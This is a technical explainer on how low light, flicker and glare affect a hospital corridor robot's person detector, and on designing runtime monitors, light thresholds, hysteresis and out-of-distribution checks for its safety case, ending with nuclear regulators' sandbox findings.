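Some lamps on a 50 Hz mains supply flicker 100 times a second, or once every 10 ms. With a 5 ms exposure, a camera may catch the bright part of a pulse in one picture and the dim part in the next, so the pictures differ in brightness. A 33 ms exposure covers more than three pulses, which evens out the light but increases motion blur.

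Slower flashing can affect detection directly. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a parked car with emergency lights on its roof. The detectors' confidence that the picture contained a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but swung below 0.4 when they were flashing. The effect was strongest in the dark. One detector's lowest confidence was 0.59 at a measured 0 lux, compared with 0.95 at 160,000 lux. Darkness alone did not cause the problem, because confidence stayed high in the dark when the emergency lights were off. A fire-alarm beacon in a dark hospital corridor might have a similar effect on a person detector, although these tests covered only cars.

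**Glare.** Bright light can cause false alarms as well as missed people. Under simulated sun glint, the Faster R-CNN detector that Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested found 63% of people instead of 88%, and its false detections rose from 33 to 655. The effect of a bright lamp depends on the camera. In one experiment in *The Power of Light* (2026), raising lamp intensity from medium to high cut a detector's mAP from 65.6% to 50.0% with one camera but raised it from 72.5% to 75.8% with another at a different angle.

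Suppose a corridor is lit to 200 lux, but a doorway in deep shadow gets only 5 lux. A person in the doorway reflects about a fortieth as much light as they would in the corridor. Because most of the picture is bright, the camera may keep its exposure short and leave the person underexposed. *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* (Molloy and McDermid, 2022) notes that cameras struggle with such contrasts and that manufacturers often respond by combining several exposures. On a moving robot, those exposures may not line up perfectly.

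Emergency lamps may have a different colour temperature from the normal lighting, so their white light looks warmer or cooler. In the strongest simulated haze in *AegisBench*, YOLOv11 detected 39% of people in grey smoke but only 10% in warm, firelit haze. Faster R-CNN did better in the warm haze, detecting 41% of people there and 30% in grey smoke. The two hazes differed in more than colour, so these figures do not isolate its effect, but they suggest that makers should test their own detector under the emergency lamps it will encounter.

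### Sensors that work without room lighting

Some sensors supply their own light or radio waves, and others need neither. Each can still miss a person in the dark.

| Sensor | How it works without room lighting | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Laser scanner (lidar) | Measures distance with its own laser light | Glass, mirrors and anything outside its scanning plane |
| Time-of-flight camera | Measures distance across a whole image with its own infrared light | Distant people and surfaces that reflect little infrared light back |
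| Camera with a near-infrared lamp | Lights the scene with infrared that people cannot see | People beyond the lamp's reach or in its shadows |
| Thermal camera | Detects heat radiation from people and objects | People behind glass or close to the background temperature |
| Radar | Measures reflected radio waves | Fine detail, and people standing still beside large metal objects |
| Contact bumper | Closes a switch when it touches something | Everything it has not yet touched |

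A lidar measures distance by timing the round trip of its own laser pulse, about 33 billionths of a second for an object 5 metres away, so turning off the corridor lights does not affect the measurement. But a lidar that scans only one horizontal plane at ankle height can miss someone sitting with their feet raised. Molloy and McDermid say the usual way to offset each sensor's weaknesses is to combine different types, which adds expense and requires more computing power.

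A lamp has a limited range because its light spreads out, so a surface twice as far away receives about a quarter as much. The infrared lamp on the wildlife camera in *ShadowWolf* (2025) reaches at most 15 metres, according to its datasheet. That range would be ample for the corridor robot, which needs 1.125 metres to brake, but too short for a fast car.

In underground trials, *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* (2025) found that adjusting a robot's lamp and camera exposure together improved feature tracking by 47%. Keeping the lamp at full brightness gave poorer results and used power that the robot needed for moving.

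Thermal cameras are well suited to finding warm people at night. In *Frequency-Guided Fusion For RGB-Thermal Semantic Segmentation* (2026), two systems that combined colour and thermal images labelled scenes more accurately at night than by day, although the night and day images showed different scenes. Thermal cameras also have faults and blind spots. Bouzoulas and colleagues had to mount their thermal camera on the car's roof because windscreen glass blocks the radiation it detects. In *TriNetra* (2026), a system that relied fully on its thermal camera scored an mAP of 66.7% with clean thermal images and 14.6% with saturated ones. Using only the colour camera instead gave 24.9%.

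A contact bumper works equally well in any light, but it cannot prevent the first touch. If the corridor robot were moving at 1.5 m/s and braked only when its bumper touched someone, it would travel another 1.125 metres before stopping. A bumper that compresses by 5 centimetres would absorb the whole braking distance only if the robot were moving at about 0.3 m/s or slower at contact.

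## Measuring the edge of the operating context

The corridor robot's ODM requires at least 100 lux, so the robot has to check the light as it drives. It does this with a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the conditions assumed in the safety case still hold. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, a page of guidance on robotics and autonomous systems (RAS), advises engineers to go through the safety case and monitor any context or assumption that safety depends on and that could stop being true during operation. Its example is the minimum lighting that some visual sensors need.

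In the corridor robot's claim tree, the light range is a context that a sensor can check continuously. The robot can also check its brakes by measuring how quickly it slows at each stop. The assumption that nobody steps out within the stopping distance is harder to monitor, because the robot can detect that it is false only when someone is already too close. The makers would have to reduce the chance of this happening, perhaps by having the robot slow down near doorways.

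A monitor can measure a condition wrongly or draw the wrong conclusion from a correct measurement. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) therefore argues separately that a vehicle determines each condition correctly, such as the type of road or the amount of snowfall, and that it correctly decides from those values whether it has left its domain. The corridor robot would make a measurement error if its sensor read 150 lux when the light was at 80 lux, and a decision error if the sensor correctly read 80 lux but a programmer had typed the limit as 10.

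### From a written limit to a check

The simplest check measures each condition directly and compares it with a permitted range. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) specifies such a check for a learned model that estimates a helicopter's weight from 14 flight parameters, each sampled at 25 moments. The software must mark the input as invalid if any value falls below its parameter's minimum or above its maximum.

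Some conditions have no dedicated sensor, so the robot has to measure a related quantity as a proxy. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car whose ODM sets a maximum intensity of rain. The car already has a rain sensor for its automatic windscreen wipers, and it treats the switch to rapid wiping as the edge of its ODM. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up at a lower intensity than the ODM's maximum. If they sped up only above that maximum, the car could be outside its ODM with the wipers still on slow.

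A robot may also calculate a condition from several sources. For *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (2025), Torens, Jünger and colleagues flew a drone that stood in for an air taxi and used its camera to look for people on the landing site. They limited the person detector to heights of 20 to 50 metres above the ground. But the drone's satellite positioning gave its height above a mathematical model of the Earth, so the monitor subtracted the terrain height given by a map. Any error in the map would carry over into the height check.

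A robot can use a simpler boundary than the real one if the simpler boundary lies inside the real one. In another of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a drone can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but it uses a single wind limit of 12 km/h. This limit still needs a justification, because it keeps the drone within its ODM only if gusts never exceed the measured wind by more than 8 km/h.

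All these methods have to meet the same condition. If C is the set of situations in the operating context and A is the set of readings that the monitor accepts, then:

reading in A ⇒ situation in C

The monitor may reject some situations inside C, causing the robot to stop when it could have safely continued.

A limit can also go unchecked because the robot has no data on it. Dario and colleagues specified clear daylight as part of the domain for their runway detector, but their images had no record of lighting or weather, so their domain monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angle.

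### Four ways to measure light

The corridor robot could get information about the light from four sources.

| Source | What it measures | Where it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Ambient light sensor on top of the robot | Light falling on the sensor | Under the one working lamp, or when something covers the sensor |
| Image brightness | Average pixel value after the camera has adjusted | When automatic exposure hides a gradual fall in light |
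| Camera exposure and gain | How much the camera is compensating for low light | In front of unusually pale or dark surfaces |
| Signal from the lighting circuit | Whether the lamps have power | When lamps have burnt out or the signal is lost |

An ambient light sensor gives the most direct measurement of lighting, but only at its own location. Suppose the only working lamp is 2 metres above the robot's sensor, which reads 200 lux. If the lamp shines equally in all directions and the walls reflect nothing, a horizontal surface at the sensor's height 5 metres ahead receives only about 10 lux. The robot would accept the 200 lux reading while driving towards a person in near-darkness.

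A light meter's error also depends on the angle of the light. Voyzey, Mazzae and colleagues (2025), in *Vehicle Automatic Lower Beam Activation System Test Procedure Development*, used a laboratory meter with a stated error of at most 2% for light arriving 30 degrees from straight on, but up to 25% at 80 degrees. Light from lamps far along a corridor reaches an upward-facing sensor at a similarly shallow angle.

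**Image brightness.** Torens and colleagues calculate brightness by converting the image to grey, averaging the pixel values and dividing by 255, which gives a number from 0 to 1. However, *Active Illumination Control in Low-Light Environments using NightHawk* explains that automatic exposure adjusts the camera to keep the average near 50%. The corridor robot's camera can lengthen its exposure from 5 to 33 milliseconds, which compensates for a 6.6-fold loss of light. Its pictures could therefore stay equally bright as the corridor faded from 200 lux to about 30, well below the 100 lux limit. In a sudden blackout, brightness would drop immediately and recover only as far as the camera could compensate.

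A camera's exposure time and gain provide some information about the light level that image brightness does not. If the camera needs a 5-millisecond exposure at 200 lux, an exposure of 10 milliseconds at the same gain and image brightness suggests 100 lux. But the estimate depends on what is in the picture. A white wall that reflects twice as much light as the usual scene would halve the exposure, so the robot would estimate 120 lux in a corridor at 60 lux. The calculation is also specific to one camera.

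**Lighting circuit.** A signal from the building can give the robot advance notice of a planned change, such as night-time dimming, but a live circuit does not prove that the lamps are shining. *Zephyron* (2026), a design for a robot arm on a mobile base, requires a lamp's recorded state to agree with its observed state, because a status icon alone is not enough evidence of light. It also treats a missing reading from its proximity sensor as unavailable, never as a sign that the path is clear. The corridor robot must likewise treat a missing lighting signal as unavailable, not as "lights on", because a power cut could stop the wireless network along with the lamps.

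Combining light measurements helps when their errors have different causes. For example, when the robot is under the only working lamp, its light sensor reads 200 lux, but its camera faces a dark corridor and lengthens its exposure. A robot that stops when either source indicates low light will stop here, but it will also stop whenever it meets a large dark object.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the corridor robot relies on an ambient light sensor whose reading can differ from the true light by up to 10% of the true value. The reading r is then at most 1.1 times the true light L, so:

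L ≥ r / 1.1

A reading of 110 lux therefore guarantees at least 100 lux at the sensor. This threshold depends on how the sensor's specification states the error. If the error were 10% of the reading instead, the makers would need a threshold of just over 111 lux. If it were 25% of the true value, as it can be for light at a shallow angle, they would need 125 lux.

The robot leaves autonomous driving when the reading falls below 110 lux and may resume once the reading has stayed at 140 lux or more for ten seconds. It also leaves autonomous driving when the reading exceeds 900 lux, because the upper limit needs a margin too.

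| Action | Sensor reading | Possible true light at that reading |
|---|---|---|
| Leave because it is too dark | 110 lux | 100 to 122 lux |
| Leave because it is too bright | 900 lux | 818 to 1,000 lux |
| Resume after darkness | 140 lux | 127 to 156 lux |

Because of the margin, the robot may stop at 120 lux, even though its makers have shown it to be safe at that level. At the normal 200 lux, the sensor reads at least 180 lux, so sensor error alone will not stop the robot.

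The gap between 110 and 140 lux is hysteresis, which means using a stricter threshold to resume than to stop. With a single threshold of 110 lux, a robot whose reading wavered between 108 and 112 would repeatedly stop and start. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a similar problem for an automated vehicle whose domain ends at a communication delay of 250 milliseconds. If the delay stays close to that value, the vehicle may cross the boundary many times without detecting it.

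Automatic headlamps already use hysteresis. UN Regulation 48, as Voyzey and colleagues describe it, requires them to come on within 2 seconds when the ambient light is at or below 1,000 lux. They must go off at 7,000 lux or more, after a delay of 5 to 300 seconds. The manufacturer decides how they behave between those levels. Voyzey and colleagues tested five cars sold in the United States, where the regulation does not apply.

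| Car (2022 model) | Lamps on at | Delay | Lamps off at | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Equinox | 1,140 lux | 25.6 s | 2,176 lux | 24.4 s |
| Hyundai Tucson | 4,240 lux | 10.4 s | Still on at about 7,000 lux | – |
| Subaru Outback | 2,700 lux | 19.8 s | 4,180 lux | 19.7 s |
| Tesla Model Y | 529 lux | 3.5 s | 2,051 lux | 9.3 s |
| Toyota Camry | 2,550 lux | 19.8 s | 6,500 lux | 16.3 s |

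Four of the cars switched their lamps off at a higher light level than they had switched them on at, and the Hyundai's lamps stayed on even at the brightest level tested. The Tesla used its forward-facing camera as the light sensor, and the others had separate sensors. The light changed in small steps a minute apart, so the delays may not apply to a sudden change such as entering a tunnel. A delay of 20 seconds may be acceptable at dusk, but the corridor robot would travel 30 metres in that time.

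### False alarms and delay

To avoid stopping for a single bad reading, the corridor robot waits for three low readings in a row. Its sensor takes a reading ten times a second (10 Hz). In the worst case the lights fail just after a reading, so the third low reading arrives 0.3 seconds later. Processing adds 0.1 seconds:

worst-case delay = 3/10 + 0.1 = 0.4 s

The robot travels 0.6 metres in that time, before it begins to brake. *Zephyron* likewise says that the total delay must include the filtering time for its proximity sensor.

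Requiring more readings reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. Suppose one reading in 1,000 is wrongly low, and that these errors are independent.

| Low readings required in a row | Worst-case delay | Distance travelled | False alarms in continuous use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 s | 0.30 m | 36 an hour |
| 2 | 0.3 s | 0.45 m | One every 28 hours |
| 3 | 0.4 s | 0.60 m | One every 3 years |
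| 5 | 0.6 s | 0.90 m | One every 3 million years |

The last column is too optimistic for a real corridor. If a porter leans over the robot and shades the sensor for half a second, all five readings will be low. Requiring a fifth reading would prevent almost no additional false alarms, because random errors are no longer the main cause.

The filter can also miss a real problem. A lamp that goes out for 0.2 seconds in every second produces only two low readings at a time, so the robot would never count three in a row and would keep driving. The makers could have it stop after any three low readings in the last 20. It would then detect the flicker in just over a second, but random errors would cause a false alarm about once a week instead of once every three years. The NightHawk system also waits for several poor images in a row before it adjusts its lamp and camera, and its designers had to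 tune the threshold to respond to large changes in light without interrupting the robot too often.

Dario and colleagues measured how often monitors raise false alarms. Their runway detector made an error on about 20% of 2,212 test images. Of all the test images, the domain monitor rejected 4.6% on which the detector had made an error and 15.9% that the detector had handled correctly, which is more than three false alarms for every error caught. A second monitor checked brightness, saturation, contrast and the number of edges in each image. When the researchers severely altered the brightness, it caught every error, but only because it rejected every image. If the corridor robot's monitor rejected every image, the robot would avoid detection errors but could not drive.

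### SACE's recognition analysis

Hawkins and colleagues ask engineers to consider four cases: approaching the ODM boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each case, the robot might recognise the boundary too early or too late (timeliness), recognise it by mistake or miss it (accuracy), or hold its conclusion too briefly or too long (hysteresis). The table gives examples for the corridor robot.

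| Case | Timeliness | Accuracy | Hysteresis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching from inside, as the lamps dim | It gives no warning until the reading reaches 110 lux | It misses the dimming because it is under the brightest lamp | Its warning clears under each lamp and returns between lamps |
| Crossing the boundary, as the power fails | It travels 0.6 m before it detects the blackout | It misses a flickering lamp, or stops because tape covers the sensor | It starts driving again when a torch briefly lights the sensor |
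| Approaching from outside, as the lamps warm up | It tells staff at 60 lux that it is about to move, but the light never reaches 100 | It mistakes a nurse's torch for the lamps | It still reports that the light is recovering after the lamps fail again |
| Re-entering, as the light returns to 200 lux | It waits ten seconds in a fire doorway | A dusty sensor reads 135 lux, so it never resumes | A brief dip every few seconds keeps restarting the ten-second wait |

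If the robot is late to recognise that it has left its operating context, it may hit someone, whereas being late to recognise that it is back inside usually just delays a delivery. Hawkins and colleagues therefore suggest a bias towards recognising the boundary early. The fire doorway is an exception, where a remedy for one failure can cause another. The ten-second wait that prevents the robot from setting off when a torch lights its sensor also keeps it in the doorway.

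The makers must show that they have dealt with each entry that could be dangerous. Tests can cover only some points along the boundary, so where its shape is complex, Hawkins and colleagues also expect simulation and analysis.

### Boundaries made of several conditions

The boundary of an operating context often depends on several conditions at once. Hawkins and colleagues mention a vehicle that may drive through fog only in daytime, below 60 mph and with at least 10 metres of visibility. An operating context can also have gaps, as with a medical image system that has enough training data only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85. A check that accepted every age from 40 to 85 would include patients between 45 and 65, for whom the system has too little training data.

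Suppose further tests showed that the corridor robot's detector also works at 60 lux, provided that the robot drives no faster than 0.5 m/s, because slower movement causes less blur. The robot now has two permitted combinations:

- at least 100 lux, at up to 1.5 m/s
- at least 60 lux, at up to 0.5 m/s

Separate ranges of "60 to 1,000 lux" and "up to 1.5 m/s" would wrongly allow the robot to drive at full speed at 60 lux. Drawing a straight line between the two tested limits would be stricter, but it would still allow 1 m/s at 80 lux, which nobody has tested.

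Floor reflectivity adds a third condition. A wet, polished floor might reflect enough glare to blind the camera at 700 lux, while a dry floor causes no problem at 1,000. If the robot cannot measure how shiny the floor is, its makers could use the cleaning schedule as a proxy or apply the wet-floor limit everywhere. The schedule would miss a spilled drink, while the stricter limit would do little to restrict the robot in a corridor that is normally at 200 lux.

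When there are too many combinations to list by hand, engineers can try to derive the boundary from recorded data. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, give each recorded situation a zone of influence that fades with distance. A new situation x gets a score αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for its closeness to each recorded situation, and the method combines the scores:

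α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) × (1 − α₂(x)) × …

If two recorded situations give scores of 0.6 and 0.5, the total is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The current situation counts as inside the operating context if the total reaches a chosen threshold. Because the total falls gradually, a robot could also use it to warn before reaching the boundary.

Christensen and colleagues tested this on data from an aircraft collision-avoidance system, after marking one region as excluded. A convex hull, the tightest shape without dents or holes that encloses all the data, wrongly accepted 54.7% of test points in the excluded region. Their method accepted 4.2%, and 0.55% once they supplied examples of what to exclude. But at a threshold meant to reject no more than 10% of situations like those recorded, it accepted only 59% of test points inside the system's known domain, because the recordings had missed large parts of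 that domain.

The method identifies the conditions covered by the data, which may differ from the conditions in which the robot is safe. If the corridor robot's logs contained hundreds of uneventful trips at 80 lux, the derived boundary would probably include 80 lux, even if the corridor had been empty each time. Christensen and colleagues therefore treat the result as one piece of evidence in a wider safety case.

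### Linking uncertainty to the operating context

A monitor that outputs only "inside" or "outside" discards information about how uncertain the robot should be. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) combine measurements of the surroundings with estimates of a learned model's uncertainty. Their example is a self-parking car that must not hit pedestrians.

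One method starts with a hazard, such as failing to detect an object, and traces its possible causes to measurable conditions, including light, fog, rain, sun angle and speed. This chain of causes becomes a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each condition changes the probability of others. As the car drives, its sensor readings set the values of the conditions, and the network updates the probability that the detector is working well enough.

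A simplified version for the corridor robot shows the effect. Suppose its detector performs adequately 99% of the time in the validated light range and 60% of the time below it. If the light sensor indicates a 90% chance that the corridor is within range, the overall probability is:

0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.951

If that chance falls to 50%, the result drops to 0.795, even if the detector's confidence in its output stays the same. The robot could respond to the lower figure before confirming that it had crossed the boundary.

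The calculation depends on numbers that may be hard to obtain. To get the 60% in this example, the makers would have to run tests in the dark, or else guess. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance typically take their initial probabilities from experts and refine them with data from simulation or operation.

They also use simulation data to learn more precise boundaries, but someone needs to check the results, because two rules in their published example can conflict. When the sun is above a certain angle and vehicle lighting is low, one rule places any speed above about 44 km/h outside the domain. Another places speeds above about 57 km/h inside it if there is little rain. In some conditions, a car at 60 km/h would satisfy both rules and be classified as both inside and outside its domain.

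## Whether a perception system can tell that it has stopped seeing

An ambient light sensor can show that the corridor has gone dark, but not whether the robot's person detector still works. The detector's own output may not show this either. For each picture, the detector scores many candidate boxes from 0 to 1 and outputs only those above a threshold, such as 0.5. The output is an empty list when a well-lit corridor has no one in it, but it may also be empty when a dark corridor has a person in it. Because each score is attached to a box, an empty list includes no low-confidence score that could serve as a warning.

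Engineers call this a silent failure. All three drone detectors in *AegisBench* failed this way at the darkest simulated level, where they found none of the 1,097 people.

An empty list is weaker evidence in the dark. Suppose a person is in view in 2% of pictures, and the detector finds 90% of people in normal light and never raises a false detection. When the list is empty, the chance that someone is there anyway is:

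(0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98) ≈ 0.2%

If the detector finds nobody in the dark, the chance that the robot is facing a person it has missed rises tenfold to 2%, although the detector's output is the same.

Navigation software can detect a loss of vision more easily than software that looks for people. The Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated by surface features that should have appeared in every picture, so a shortage of them was a sign of trouble. Detecting few or no people in a hospital corridor is not such a sign, because the corridor is often empty.

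A silent failure can also disable safety measures that depend on the detector. In the self-parking car that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance describe, an emergency brake engages when the object detector identifies an obstacle within a critical distance. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the brake does not engage.

### How a model can monitor itself

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* lists three aims for this kind of monitoring: to identify anomalous inputs, uncertainty in the model, and unsafe outputs. Several families of methods serve these aims, and each family can fail in darkness.

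The simplest method uses the model's confidence. For each box, the detector produces a raw score fᵢ for every class, such as person, trolley or background, and converts the raw scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

A monitor can raise an alarm when the highest probability is low. But these probabilities depend only on the differences between raw scores. Raw scores of 8, 1 and 0 give the first class a probability of 99.9%, and so do raw scores of 3, −4 and −5, although the second set is much weaker overall. An energy score keeps that information:

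E = −log Σⱼ exp(fⱼ)

The energy is −8.0 for the first set and −3.0 for the second. The makers record the usual energies in well-lit pictures, and the monitor raises an alarm when the energy is unusually high. This works if darkness lowers all the raw scores. If the detector instead gives "background" a raw score of 8 and the other classes 0, the energy is again −8.0 and the monitor raises no alarm. Either method also has to examine the boxes that the detector discards, because in the dark it may discard all of them.

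Another method examines the model's internal values, called features. The makers run well-lit training pictures through the detector and record the average features μ and their covariance Σ, which describes how the features vary together. For each new picture with features z, the monitor calculates the Mahalanobis distance:

d = √((z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ))

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently. In a dark picture, one is three standard deviations below its average and the other is four below, so the distance d is √(3² + 4²) = 5. If the features of well-lit pictures follow a bell curve, only 1% of those pictures have a distance above 3.03, so a threshold there would catch the dark picture. Real detectors have hundreds or thousands of features, and darkness may not move them as far from their averages. For example, a dark corridor and a blank white wall both lack edges,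 so their features may be similar.

**Reconstruction error.** A second model learns to compress well-lit pictures and rebuild them. The monitor compares each of the n original pixel values xᵢ with the rebuilt value x̂ᵢ:

r = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)²

A model should make larger errors when reconstructing unfamiliar images, but darkness can make the error smaller. If every pixel is between 0 and 0.02 on a scale of 0 to 1, a model that outputs a plain black image has a mean squared error of at most 0.0004. A typical well-lit corridor might have an error of 0.002, so an alarm that responds only to large errors would accept the dark image. The makers could add an alarm for unusually small errors or rescale the contrast first, though rescaling would also magnify the noise.

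An ensemble is a group of separately trained models. If five detectors score a half-hidden person at 0.9, 0.7, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the standard deviation of the scores is about 0.3, which indicates an uncertain result. In a blackout, all five might score the same person at 0.02. The standard deviation would then be zero, which would look like certainty that nobody was there.

A disagreement between sensors is more useful when they work in different ways. If a lidar measures a person-sized object 3 metres ahead and the camera-based detector finds nothing, at least one of them is wrong. The corridor robot has no second sensor for detecting people at a distance, but it could compare its camera images with a map. Suppose the hospital puts a printed marker on every door frame, so that the camera has something to detect even when the corridor is empty. If the map shows three markers ahead and the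 camera detects none, the camera probably has a problem. The markers would need to be about as hard to detect as a person in dark clothes, because the camera might still detect a bold black-and-white pattern when it could no longer detect people.

A monitor that combines the model's uncertainty with measurements of the surroundings, like the Bayesian network of Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, needs measurements fine enough to show which side of an operating limit the robot is on. Their "very dark day" lighting category runs from 10.8 to about 107.5 lux. The corridor robot's limit of 100 lux falls inside that category, so a monitor that used it would treat 105 lux and 12 lux alike.

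### Measuring how well a monitor works

The true-positive rate is the share of bad pictures that trigger a monitor's alarm, and the false-positive rate is the share of good pictures that do. Researchers often combine the two into the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The AUROC is the chance that the monitor gives a randomly chosen bad picture a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen good one. A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1.

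A monitor with a high AUROC can still be a poor alarm. Suppose the scores for dark and normal pictures follow two bell curves of equal width, and the AUROC is 0.95. If the threshold is set for a 1% false-positive rate, the monitor catches only half of the dark pictures. Lowering the threshold until it catches 95% of them raises the false-positive rate to about 25%. Catching 95% at a 1% false-positive rate would require an AUROC of about 0.9975.

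By these measures, the domain monitor in the runway tests by Dario and colleagues did little better than chance. It caught about 23% of the detector's errors and rejected about 20% of the images that the detector had handled correctly. A monitor's usefulness also depends on what counts as a bad picture. Their other monitor rejected every image after a severe change in brightness. It was useless for finding the detector's errors, but it worked every time as a warning that the light had changed.

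The two goals can conflict for the corridor robot. Simulations by Pais and colleagues showed that raising a camera's gain can keep a person detector close to its normal performance in low light. A monitor that detected the change in light would stop the robot while the person detector still worked. That stop would still be correct if the robot had left the conditions in its safety case, but it would not show that the detector had failed.

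Other tests under changed light also give mixed results. The flashing lights in the *PaniCar* experiment sharply lowered detectors' confidence, so a monitor could have used that drop as a warning. But the learned tracking systems that Chauhan and colleagues tested gave a position even for black frames, so a monitor could not tell from the presence of a position whether the image contained any usable information.

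### The cost of a 1% false-alarm rate

A monitor that raises a false alarm on 1% of good pictures sounds accurate. But suppose it checks ten pictures a second during an eight-hour shift:

10 × 3,600 × 8 = 288,000 pictures

288,000 × 0.01 = 2,880 false alarms

That is one every ten seconds on average. If the robot stopped for each alarm, it would rarely finish a delivery.

Real blackouts are so rare that nearly all the alarms would be false. Suppose the robot works one shift a day and the lights fail for ten minutes once a year. If the monitor catches 95% of the 6,000 dark pictures, it raises 5,700 correct alarms that year, but it also raises about 1.05 million false ones. Only about one alarm in 185 is correct, even though the monitor classifies about 99% of the pictures correctly.

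As with the light sensor, the robot could wait for several alarms in a row. But errors in successive pictures are not independent. The robot moves only 15 centimetres between checks, so a shiny patch of floor that causes one false alarm will probably still be in view for the next.

If each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, the 2,880 false alarms come in about 288 runs, averaging ten alarms each. The table allows 0.1 seconds for processing.

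| Alarms required in a row | Worst-case delay | Distance travelled before braking | False stops if errors are independent | False stops if errors come in runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.4 s | 0.60 m | One every 3.5 shifts | 233 a shift |
| 5 | 0.6 s | 0.90 m | One every 35,000 shifts | 189 a shift |
| 10 | 1.1 s | 1.65 m | Practically none | 112 a shift |
| 50 | 5.1 s | 7.65 m | Practically none | 1 or 2 a shift |

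A five-second wait would make the false stops tolerable, but the robot would travel more than 7 metres in the dark before it began to brake.

The delays in the table also hold only if the monitor raises an alarm on every dark picture. Each miss restarts the count. If the monitor caught 80% of dark pictures and its misses were independent, it would take an average of about 42 pictures, or more than four seconds, to get ten alarms in a row.

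Filtering over time therefore works best against brief, unrelated errors. If an error persists, the makers need to find its cause, such as the shiny floor, or use a second source of information that the floor does not affect.

### Two trials by nuclear regulators

Nuclear regulators have considered whether an AI system should monitor itself at all. In 2023, Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation and the Environment Agency piloted a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a proposed technology before anyone deploys it. They present the findings in *Regulators' Pioneer Fund (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology)*.

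The pilot covered two applications. One was a robotic glovebox, a sealed enclosure where robot arms handle highly radioactive material, and the other was an AI system to help inspect plant structures for defects. The participants thought it would be difficult to train the inspection system to identify failures of components such as the camera or lighting, and concluded that non-AI protection systems should do this instead.

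That difference limits what the remark shows about robots. The workshop initially assumed that the inspection system's output could not affect the plant unless a person acted on it, so there would be time to check a doubtful result, whereas the corridor robot has about a second. The lighting in the remark was also part of the inspection system, so its failure would be a fault, while a power cut in a corridor is an excursion. The remark itself is one sentence recording a group's judgement, with no experiment behind it. The difficulty is still plausible, because a camera can fail in many ways and makers may have few examples of each.

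Participants in the glovebox discussion noted that training data include assumptions about conditions such as lighting and temperature, and that the real installation has to reproduce those conditions. They therefore suggested that some tests normally done at the factory might have to be done on site. For the corridor robot, this would mean testing the detector under the hospital's own lamps.

Where failure would have significant consequences, ONR and the Environment Agency advise users to assume that the AI component has failed, setting its probability of failure to 1, until there are methods for assessing the uncertainty in AI systems. Participants applied similar reasoning to the glovebox. The main change they identified was a containment strong enough to withstand any force the robot arm could exert in a fault.

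Under the assumption, the corridor robot's makers would have to show that it was safe even if the detector never found anyone, in any light. They could not show this at 1.5 m/s, but at 0.3 m/s a contact bumper might be enough to support the argument.

The participants also considered a voting system in which two of four channels must agree. This helps when the channels fail for different reasons, but four detectors that receive the same black image would probably all detect nobody.

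A second project, which produced ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), covered AI for interpreting radiographs of welds and for characterising nuclear waste. It did not return to camera or lighting failure. The report found that unintended changes, such as shifts in the data, can invalidate earlier evidence about an AI system. It also advised users to balance false positives against false negatives according to the consequences of each.

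The weld proposal has a problem similar to the detector's empty list. A radiographer would review every radiograph in which the AI system found a defect that needed action, but only a sample of those it cleared. A defect the system missed would therefore get the least checking. The developers had also trained and tested the models only on images of defects, so their tests could not measure how often the system would raise a false alarm on a sound weld.

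In one of the waste proposals, an AI system finds particular items by camera, and a separate non-AI detector then measures their gamma radiation. The gamma detector needs no light, so a lighting failure should not affect it. But the proposal describes it as checking the items that the AI system has identified, so it could correct a wrong identification, but an item that the camera missed might never reach it. Missed items matter because the AI system's detection performance was about 80%, while the existing manual process, which also uses gamma checks, sends no items to the wrong place.

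Research for ONR is broadly consistent with the 2023 pilot. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component, partly because AI systems often lack a clear specification of how they should behave. In its summary of the research, ONR says there is still no suitable way to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences, but that AI can work alongside other technologies in many nuclear applications. Adelard also helped to run the 2023 pilot, so the agreement is not fully independent evidence.

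### Learned monitors and independent monitors

The best argument for a learned monitor is that it can detect changes that no simple sensor measures. If condensation forms on the corridor robot's lens, the ambient light sensor will still read 200 lux. Smoke, a smear of dirt or a bright reflection could also spoil the image while the light reading stays within its limits. A monitor that examines the image might detect all of these, and combinations that the makers never listed.

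But a monitor that depends on the same things as the detector may fail at the same time. Suppose that a fleet's detectors stop working 1,000 times, and a learned monitor misses 5% of these failures. That leaves 50 without an alarm. If one failure in ten has a cause that also disables the monitor, the total becomes:

100 + 0.05 × 900 = 145

Reducing the monitor's own miss rate from 5% to 1% would only lower the total to 109. After that, the makers would gain more by removing the shared cause than by improving the monitor further.

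Independence is a matter of degree, so it helps to list what each monitor shares with the detector.

| Monitor | Shared with the detector | If the lights fail | If the lens fogs at 200 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector's confidence | Camera, model and training data | May raise no alarm | May raise no alarm |
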